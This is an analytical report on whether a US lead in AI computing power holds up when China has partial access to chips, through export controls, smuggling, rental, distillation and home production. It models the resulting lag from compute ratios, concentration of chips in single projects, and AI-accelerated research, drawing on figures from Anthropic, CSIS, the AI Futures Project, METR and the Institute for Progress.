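# Does a Lead in Computing Power Survive a Rival's Partial Access to Chips?

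## What does it mean to say that more computing power will decide the contest?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those chips. Some policy analysts argue that compute will decide which country leads in AI, and through AI in economic and military power. Most of these arguments concern the United States and China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the two countries together account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.

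Every such argument also depends on an assumption, often unstated, about how many chips the weaker side can still get. China buys some American chips lawfully, smuggles others, rents more in foreign data centres and makes a growing number at home. It has partial access, meaning that it can get some advanced chips, by any route, but fewer or worse ones than it would buy in an open market. A lead that looks decisive against a rival with no chips may look less decisive against one with partial access.

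### What the chips do and how analysts count them

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers in large grids. The graphics processing unit (GPU), first built to draw images for games, suits this work because it does many identical multiplications at once. GPUs displaced ordinary processors in AI for this reason, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

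A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference place different demands on a chip, which is limited both by how fast it can calculate and by its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can fetch numbers from memory.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to perform some 300 operations on every byte it reads. Training meets that easily because the chip processes thousands of fragments of text together and reuses each weight for all of them, so arithmetic limits its speed. A chatbot, however, writes its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again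 for each fragment. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a chip serving a single user performs about one operation per byte, and its arithmetic units sit almost idle. Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so memory bandwidth often limits inference, but not always.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, is designed to ease this bottleneck, but it has not kept up with processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. HBM is also the part that China finds hardest to make in quantity.

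To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They add up the peak arithmetic speed of all the chips and divide by the speed of one H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The unit is convenient, but it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has fewer cores than the H100 but fast memory, and Nvidia tuned it for inference, so a count in H100e understates its value to a company that mainly serves users. A compute ratio (the leader's compute divided by the rival's) is therefore a better guide to who can train the larger model than to who can run more copies of it. US regulators use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation and is about 15,800 for an H100.

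### The controls so far

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a license for it. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes how the United States first blocked chips, then the software and machines for making them, then the machines' components. The table's entries up to 2025 rest mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), a chronology by the Chinese business publication Caixin. The date of the Huawei listing comes from an anonymous web page, *The Complete Timeline of US-China Technology Decoupling*.

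| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The US Commerce Department puts the Chinese technology company Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them. |
| May 2020 | Commerce extends the requirement to any firm in the world that uses US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. |
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts sales to China as a whole of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the machines for making such chips. |
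| July–September 2023 | Japan restricts 23 types of chipmaking tool. The Netherlands begins to require licences for some of its own. |
| October 2023 | Commerce adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. |
| December 2024 | Commerce restricts HBM and 24 types of chipmaking tool, and lists 140 more entities. |
| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of country. The Trump administration abandons it in May. |
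| April–August 2025 | Commerce demands a licence for the H20, then approves sales on terms that give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. |
| January 2026 | Commerce moves the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. |
| November 2026 | Commerce extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. |

As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, still presumes it will deny licenses to export the newest chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets a case-by-case policy for H200-class chips, remains in effect, but Nvidia has stopped shipping those chips to China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

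The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

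Several of these steps responded to workarounds. The 2023 rule covered chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the 2022 rule, and BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries. China's access to American chips has risen and fallen since 2019 but has never reached zero.

### Anthropic's argument of May 2026

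On 14 May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the strongest current version of the claim that more computing power will decide the contest. Its paper on "two scenarios for global AI leadership", *2028* (2026), argues from four premises.

The argument starts from the premise that compute is the main input to AI. For more than a decade, models have improved as developers used more of it, and Anthropic attributes most of the past gains to that increase alone. Talent, data and better algorithms also matter, but in Anthropic's view they are of no use without enough compute. A lab cannot make up for a shortage just by devising better algorithms, because finding them takes experiments, which use compute. Anthropic expects this link between compute and algorithms to strengthen as AI models take over more of the research, so that a lead in chips becomes a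 lead in algorithms and then a lasting lead in AI.

A lead in computing power can also mean control of the supply. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together make the leading chips, the memory and the machines that produce both. *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 overview from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, reports that American firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, and that the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. The 96 per cent (Nvidia 67, Google 18 and Amazon 11) is counted by who designs the chips, so an Nvidia chip running in Shanghai counts as American. Control over production gives Washington the power to withhold chips, but does not show that it has withheld them.

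The third premise is that China cannot make enough chips of its own. It lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot produce high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total compute output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

If compute decides the contest and China has so little, Chinese models should be far behind, yet Anthropic puts the American lead at only "at least several months". Its explanation, the fourth premise, is that Chinese labs keep up by smuggling chips, by using data centres outside China and by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies close these channels, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

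Anthropic has a stake in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese labs for customers, complains that they distil American models, and asks Congress and the administration to act against them. Export controls can also restrict Anthropic itself. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences before the company could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic's stake does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check where the numbers come from. Both headline figures assume that the policy has already worked. Anthropic gives no calculation for the first, the range of 12 to 24 months. The second, that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, comes from an outside study and applies only if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese access.

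In the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the size of the American lead depends mostly on China's access to foreign chips, chipmaking tools and models. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months. China's own chip industry is weak in both, so home production does not explain the difference. In the first scenario, Washington has funded serious enforcement, smugglers and offshore users struggle to get chips, and China's chipmakers cannot obtain advanced tools. In the second, distillation continues, Chinese labs use chips overseas, enforcement on tools is lax and the United States has loosened its limits on chip sales. Anthropic also varies how fast each country puts AI to use, and a fast Chinese roll-out accounts for much of the shift in economic and military power, but adoption does not explain the gap between the models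 themselves. The forecast of a long lead therefore assumes that China has lost most of its access.

Anthropic offers no estimate for the case between these two scenarios, in which enforcement improves but a fair number of chips still get through. The history of the controls makes that case at least as plausible as either extreme. American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when the Western committee that coordinated export controls delayed its adversaries from acquiring technology but did not stop them.

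### What would make the claim robust

A conclusion is robust to partial access if it holds at every level of access the evidence supports for the rival, not just the level the argument assumes. To check this, an analyst has to state the conclusion precisely enough that it could fail, then raise the rival's assumed access until it does. The level at which the conclusion fails is the break-even point. The conclusion is robust if that point is far above what the rival could plausibly get by smuggling or renting chips, and it is already false if the rival's current access exceeds that point.

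Suppose a conclusion holds only if the leader has at least R times as much compute as the rival. Let L be the leader's compute, H the compute the rival makes at home, and A the compute it gets by all other routes. The ratio is L / (H + A), so the conclusion fails once A exceeds L / R − H.

Partial access to foreign chips can greatly narrow a lead in computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. China's total included 1.9 million Huawei chips and 2.7 million that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Without the Nvidia chips, the ratio would have been 7.5 to 1. If a conclusion required, hypothetically, a ratio of at least 5 to 1, it would hold only up to about 960,000 imported chips, and China's lawful purchases were nearly three times that. Using raw counts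 understates the American lead, because American chips are faster on average, while leaving out smuggled chips and China's use of foreign clouds overstates it.

The same paper shows why an argument must first specify what a lead in computing power would decide. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. China could do this even if the national totals favored the United States by 3 to 1, or even 7 to 1. So a claim about the ratio may be well supported even if a claim about the lag, the time the rival needs to reach a capability the leader already has, is not. A claim about military power needs a further test.

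The rival's access can come by four routes:

- Licensed sales are lawful purchases of chips that the exporting government has approved, usually weaker than the best on the market.
- Smuggling diverts chips from a lawful supply chain to a buyer whom the rules bar, as investigators suspect of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed in the case that ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes.
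- Rental gives a company the use of chips over a network while the hardware stays in another country, and until November 2026 US rules left most of it alone.
- Home production replaces foreign chips with domestic ones, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and depends in turn on access to foreign tools and memory.

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without transferring any chips, so it can shorten the lag while the compute ratio stays the same.

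## How does a lead in chips become a lead in AI?

People who expect compute to bring "dominance" in AI may mean any of four things. The leader may reach each new capability some months before the rival. It may run more AI systems at once. It may cross a threshold that the rival never reaches. Or its lead may compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The rival's access to chips affects these outcomes differently. A rival that doubles its compute halves the leader's advantage in the number of systems, but shortens the lag by only a few months, and the extra compute may make no difference to whether the rival reaches a threshold.

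### A lead in time

Developers can get more out of training by using more or faster hardware, or by finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. Effective compute is the hardware's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A lab that doubles its hardware and halves the operations its training needs has four times as much effective compute.

Suppose the leader has effective compute E today and the rival has E / R, where R is the compute ratio. Both grow by a factor of g each year. After T years the rival has (E / R) × g^T, and it reaches the leader's present level when that equals E. So g^T = R, and the lag in years is

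T = ln(R) / ln(g)

If g = 10, for example, a ratio of 31 gives a lag of about 18 months, a ratio of 4 gives 7 months, and a ratio of 1.5 gives 2 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, each doubling of the rival's compute shortens the lag by 3.6 months, whether the rival starts far behind or close. Each extra year of lag requires a ratio ten times as large.

Anthropic's forecast pairs a compute ratio of about 11 with a lead of 12 to 24 months. At g = 10, a ratio of 11 gives a lead of 12.5 months, near the bottom of that range, while a lead of 24 months would need a ratio of 100. With a ratio of 11, any lead beyond 12.5 months would have to come from something other than the chip count, such as an end to distillation or a lead that compounds.

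The formula assumes that the ratio stays constant, that both sides have the same algorithms, and that the best project in each country can use the same share of national compute. It also needs a realistic value of g.

### How fast effective compute grows

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys only about 1.5 times as much performance as a year earlier.

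Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one scale of capability, then compares models that share a training recipe but differ in compute to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. It attributes the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the results for three families of models range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. For frontier models, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

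Multiplying the central estimates, 5 and 6, gives a g of 30, three times the illustrative value. The table shows the lag for several combinations.

| Hardware growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | g | Lag if R = 31 | Lag if R = 4 | Lag if R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (none) | 5 | 26 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Illustration | Illustration | 10 | 18 months | 7 months | 2 months |
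| 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 15 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 12 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 9 | 45 | 11 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |

The hardware figure of 2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate of yearly growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold. It may be the better guide for the long term, since training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

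The value of g is very uncertain, but the lag depends on its logarithm, so raising g from 10 to 30 shortens every lag by only about a third. With a ratio of 4, the rival is between 3 and 10 months behind even at the extremes of g.

Assuming a constant ratio is demanding because it requires the rival's supply of new chips to keep growing. If the world's chipmakers sell 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the rival has to acquire 2.5 times as much each year to keep its share. A smuggling route that delivers the same quantity every year soon makes little difference. If a rival starts with a quarter of the leader's compute and then gets no new chips, it still benefits from better algorithms, so its effective compute grows sixfold a year while the leader's grows thirtyfold. Its lag is about 9 months at the start. A year later, the ratio in chips has risen to 20 and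 the lag to about 20 months. The flow of new chips therefore matters more to a lead in time than the existing stock does.

### Whether both sides have the same algorithms

If the leader's algorithms are m times as efficient as the rival's, the ratio in the formula becomes R × m. At g = 10, a twofold advantage in algorithms adds 3.6 months to the lag, the same as a twofold advantage in chips.

Analysts disagree about how far algorithms spread. Frontier developers have grown secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, argues instead in *Why America Wins* (2025) that algorithmic secrets are "leaky" because labs read each other's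 papers, question each other's models and hire each other's researchers. It thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of one another.

An experiment on small models gives some idea of how much progress is open to everyone. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. With hardware growing fivefold a year, public methods alone would put g at about 9, close to the illustrative 10.

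That figure probably misses part of what the leading labs know. Patel and Han argue that better model design is valuable mainly because it lets developers train on huge numbers of chips without the run breaking down. Their experiment could not measure this benefit because it used far less compute than a frontier lab does.

Some methods also help large projects more than small ones, so two sides that know the same methods may not gain equally from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern training methods with an older type of network, the LSTM. For very small models, the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. For a 2023 training budget some ten million times bigger, the extrapolated saving is more than 3,000-fold. The gap in scale between a leader and a rival with a quarter of its chips is far smaller than that, so the rival's disadvantage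 should be modest.

### Concentration and *Why America Wins*

Each AI model is built by a single project, which never has all of its country's chips. Concentration is the share of a country's compute that one AI project can use. If the leader's best project uses a share c1 of its country's compute and the rival's best project uses a share c2, the lag depends on the ratio of the two projects' compute, R × c1 / c2, where R is the ratio of the leader's total compute to the rival's. A rival with few chips can therefore shorten its lag by pooling them in one project.

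*Why America Wins* bases its case on the AI Futures Project's estimate that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The group expected these shares to hold through 2027, which would keep the American share at five times China's. But American compute is divided among companies. Google had about 15 per cent of the world total and OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent. In the forecast, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until one national project controls 10 per cent of world compute, two-thirds of the country's total. The top American company would then have 15 to 20 per cent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project, and China would be 3 to 6 months behind through 2028.

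A compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 does not by itself produce a lag of 3 to 6 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag is 2 to 4 months, and if it grows thirtyfold, about 1 to 2 months. The AI Futures Project gives no calculation that leads from the ratio to the lag. For the lag to last 3 to 6 months, effective compute would have to grow only about four- or fivefold a year, or the American project would need some other advantage as well.

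The next table changes the inputs one at a time, with g at 10.

| Assumption | Top US project, share of world compute | Top Chinese project, share of world compute | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the forecast | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 | 2–4 months |
| China does not pool, and its best lab has 1% | 15–20% | 1% | 15–20 | 14–16 months |
| China pools every chip it has | 15–20% | 15% | 1–1.3 | 0–1.5 months |
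| The US also pools two-thirds of its chips | 50% | 10% | 5 | 8 months |
| The top US company has only 10–15% | 10–15% | 10% | 1–1.5 | 0–2 months |
| China's national share falls to 5%, two-thirds pooled | 15–20% | 3.3% | 4.5–6 | 8–9 months |
| China's national share rises to 25%, two-thirds pooled | 15–20% | 16.7% | 0.9–1.2 | No lag, or up to 1 month |

The 1 per cent in the second row is roughly the forecast figure for DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model drew wide attention in early 2025. Whether China pools its chips makes more difference than any other change in the table, and export controls do not settle that political and organisational question.

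The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative. It assumes that the United States enforces its controls badly and barely concentrates its compute, while China quickly concentrates nearly all of its own. It notes that relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead. But the lead disappears once the Chinese project has 15 to 20 per cent of world compute. If China pools two-thirds of its chips, the country would need 22.5 to 30 per cent of world compute to reach that level. That is only 1.5 to 2 times its share in the forecast, a thin margin for a claim about dominance.

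The forecast also supports its stable ratio with figures on spending. In 2025 Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, and the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them, so American companies were adding roughly 6.4 times as much compute a year. Since this exceeds the existing ratio of 5, the gap would slowly widen. But the forecast dates from 2025, so its figures for spending, prices and shares come from before Washington opened H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026 and restricted rental abroad in November.

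The AI Futures Project expects the American lead to depend heavily on enforcement. It forecasts a slight lead in 2027 that almost disappears by 2030 if enforcement is weak, and a large lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond if enforcement is strong. The title fits the strong-enforcement forecast much better.

### A lead in the number of systems

Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that having enough chips to put a good model to work matters more than having the model. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but did not think this would be decisive. A country with few chips can still put enough of them into one important training run, but it cannot support as many leading companies, try as many approaches or serve as many users as a country with more.

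Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees. Each one needs compute, so a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. They can work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself, and the gains add up over time. Heim puts the American advantage at "roughly 10 times", but the chart in the same article shows the United States with 77 per cent of world compute and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4.

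The leader's advantage in AI workers is proportional to the ratio of computing power, while the lag depends on the ratio's logarithm. If the ratio falls from 10 to 5, the advantage in workers falls by half, but the lag at g = 10 shrinks only from 12 months to about 8. At a ratio of 1.5, the lag is a barely noticeable two months, but the leader can still run 50 per cent more systems, which could matter a good deal if those systems do much of a country's work. Partial access therefore steadily reduces a lead in numbers, but doesn't quite make it trivial unless the rival reaches parity.

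The proportion holds only if other things are equal. The number of AI workers a country can run is its total compute, times the share it gives to running models, divided by the compute each worker uses. A rival can run more workers than its chip count implies if its models are more efficient, if it uses a smaller share of its compute for research and training, or if its chips, like the H20, are better at inference than their H100e figure implies. Some AI workers on American chips also serve other economies, since American companies sell AI services all over the world.

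Pooling also leaves the rival with fewer chips for everything else. In *Why America Wins*, China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project, which leaves 5 for every other company and ministry. The United States has 55 to 60 points outside its top project. Pooling narrows the American lead between the top projects to a ratio of 2 or less, but the ratio everywhere else is 11 or 12. China can use the national project's chips to serve the rest of its economy only between training runs.

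### A threshold the rival cannot reach

Some arguments for controls depend on the leader reaching a particular level of capability that the rival does not, such as AI that can find weaknesses in any computer network. A model by Pilz and colleagues can be used to test this. In the model, a developer's performance depends on how much it invests in compute and how efficiently it turns that investment into performance. This efficiency rises every year.

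Under the access effect, any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The performance effect is that any given investment buys a better model. The leader gains from the same improvements as everyone else and moves on to new capabilities. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor reaches a new capability first, a middling one reaches it later, and eventually even an individual can afford it. By then the large investor is far ahead again, so capabilities spread without changing the order of the developers.

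Under this model, the rival eventually reaches any threshold that the leader can reach, after the lag. A threshold becomes a permanent barrier only if progress stops after the leader has reached it and before the rival has. Suppose effective compute levels off when the leader has E* and the rival has E* / R. The rival then never gains any capability that needs more than E* / R, which is about 3 per cent of the leader's final level if R is 31 and 25 per cent if R is 4. A capability that needs 10 per cent is therefore out of the rival's reach at a ratio of 31 but within it at a ratio of 4. Extra chips give the rival that capability only if they are enough to take it past the threshold. CSIS makes the same kind of argument when it says that China needs only enough chips in one place to match the largest training runs.

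The leader might also use its head start to shut the rival out. Pilz and colleagues suggest that when a new capability first appears, only the largest investors can exploit it, and they face little or no competition for a while. They may tie customers to their products or use early profits to cut their costs. Where one side gains only by beating the other, as in financial trading, even a small advantage can be worth a lot. These possibilities make a short lag more valuable without making it longer. They also require the leader to use that time, and a chip count can't show whether it does.

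If a task has a performance ceiling, a large compute lead will eventually stop mattering for the quality of the model, though the leader could still run more copies of it. For example, software could already identify more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so later advances in efficiency barely improved the leaders' results and let everyone else catch up.

Pilz and colleagues relax several of their assumptions, and most of the changes favour large investors, which have raised their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries to themselves. The main exception is that a leader may publish a model's weights, or a spy may steal them. The rival then passes the threshold without training a model of its own, and needs only enough chips to run the leader's.

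### A lead that compounds

The most ambitious claim, which Anthropic makes, is that the lag grows by itself because better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger in 2026. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

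In this loop, chips run both the AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated what it would take to double the overall rate of progress. Since better algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold. Without more compute for experiments, a huge increase in research labour produces only a modest increase in speed.

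An equation that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes it possible to put the rival into this picture. The pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two countries have the same number of good researchers and AI does little of the work, the leader's software progresses R^0.45 times as fast as the rival's, where R is the ratio of their computing power. A ratio of 31 makes the leader's progress 4.7 times as fast, a ratio of 4 makes it 1.9 times as fast, and a ratio of 1.5 makes it 1.2 times as fast. If AI does all the research, labour also depends on chips, so the exponents add up to one and the leader progresses R times as fast. Automation would therefore make the rival's access to chips more important than it is now. The equation leaves out copying between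 labs and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, both of which help the side that is behind.

Tadepalli uses the equation to question METR's figure of 80 per cent. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion to the productivity gain, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. That would strengthen the argument for chip controls, because hardware would account for more of the acceleration.

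The same equation also weakens the argument in *Why America Wins* that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would make little difference. The AI Futures Project based this on a model in which a thousandfold increase in research talent sped up progress only 25-fold, because compute held it back. But small increases can matter even when enormous ones run into diminishing returns. In the equation that Tadepalli uses, four times the labour makes research 2.1 times as fast, and so does five times the compute. A fourfold advantage in talent would therefore cancel the whole American lead in research compute. The AI Futures Project's better argument is that China may have no such advantage, because the United States recruits researchers from all over the world.

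Faster progress shortens the lag if the rival shares it and lengthens the lag if only the leader speeds up. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, doubling the leader's pace raises g from 10 to 100. If a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute speeds up too, its lag falls from 7 months to less than 4, because it covers the same distance twice as fast. If the same rival stays at g = 10, it is 19 months behind after one year and 31 months behind after two.

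The clearest sign of a recent acceleration comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

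This does not mean that g has risen sevenfold. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason and use tools, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though later training greatly improved the models. Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen in a straight line since September 2024. For models with downloadable weights, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability at a constant loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. A rival with too few chips for bigger pretraining runs could perhaps improve at about half the usual pace by other means, though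 those use compute too.

Whether a rival shares the speed-up depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute all at once. Such a jump adds a fixed number of months to a rival's lag, and the rival can recover them by making the same improvements. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps both gained from training models to reason, and Anthropic did so later. If so, the technique took about a year to pass from one leading lab to another, and a Chinese lab could presumably adopt it too.

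If Cotra is right that AI is doing much of the work, the rival is in a worse position, because it would need both comparable models and the chips to run them as researchers. The public evidence cannot show whether Cotra is right, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so at least part of its advantage is knowledge that another lab could use. Chip controls do not stop that knowledge from spreading.

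## How do analysts recalculate the lead when a rival has some access?

Analysts write the rival's compute as a sum with one term for each route of access, vary one or more of the terms, and recompute the ratio between the leader's compute and the rival's. The arithmetic is easy. Analysts disagree mostly about what to put into each term and what the ratio should measure.

The simplest break-even formula, L / R − H, holds the leader's compute constant. That is wrong when chip factories are already running flat out, because chips for the rival then displace chips for the leader. H and A still stand for the rival's home production and its other access. Let L now be the compute the leader would gain if the rival got none of its chips, and k the compute the leader loses for each unit of A. The ratio is

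R = (L − k × A) / (H + A)

Solving for A gives the access at which the ratio falls to any chosen R:

A = (L − R × H) / (R + k)

If chipmakers can expand to meet the extra demand, k is zero and the simple formula returns.

### Nine scenarios for the B30A

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, is the fullest published use of this method. The institute, a Washington research group that favours tight controls, wrote it while Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the B30A chip. Nvidia's best chip at the time was the B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200. The B30A was to have half the B300's speed and memory at about half the price. A Chinese lab could therefore match an American data centre by linking twice as many chips, which the institute estimated would cost only about 20 per cent more. The Trump administration refused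 the sale in November 2025.

The institute forecast that American companies would produce chips worth 26.1 million H100e in 2026 and Chinese companies about 630,000. It assumed that American buyers would take 75 per cent of the American output that did not go to China, and other countries the rest. With no exports or smuggling to China, the United States gains 19.6 million H100e, and the ratio of its gain to China's is 31. In the other eight scenarios, part of the American output goes to China. Chipmakers expand production to meet Chinese demand in four of these. In the other four, supply is fixed, so k is 0.75, because Americans would have bought three quarters of the chips that China takes.

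| Scenario for 2026 | Share of planned American output that China gets | Ratio if supply expands | Ratio if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 0% | 31 | 31 |
| Exports banned, some smuggling | 4% | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30A sales, conservative | 16% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30A sales, baseline | 28% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American companies sell, aggressive | 45% | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1 to 1) |

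All these ratios follow from the formula. For the aggressive case with expanding supply, the institute gives China's share of planned output as 31 per cent, but the ratio of 1.6 requires 45 per cent. The 31 per cent is China's share of the total after supply expands from 100 parts to 145, with the extra 45 going to China.

The institute based its demand figures on precedent. Before the 2022 controls, Nvidia earned 26 per cent of its revenue in China. It makes 63 per cent of American AI chips by computing power, so that comes to 16 per cent of the industry's output. For the baseline, the institute raised Nvidia's China share to 45 per cent because several makers of chipmaking tools had earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China in 2024, when Chinese firms were stockpiling. The aggressive case applies the same 45 per cent to the whole industry, including Google and Amazon, which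 normally rent out their own chips rather than sell them. The 4 per cent for smuggling is the institute's estimate of the share that smugglers took in 2024.

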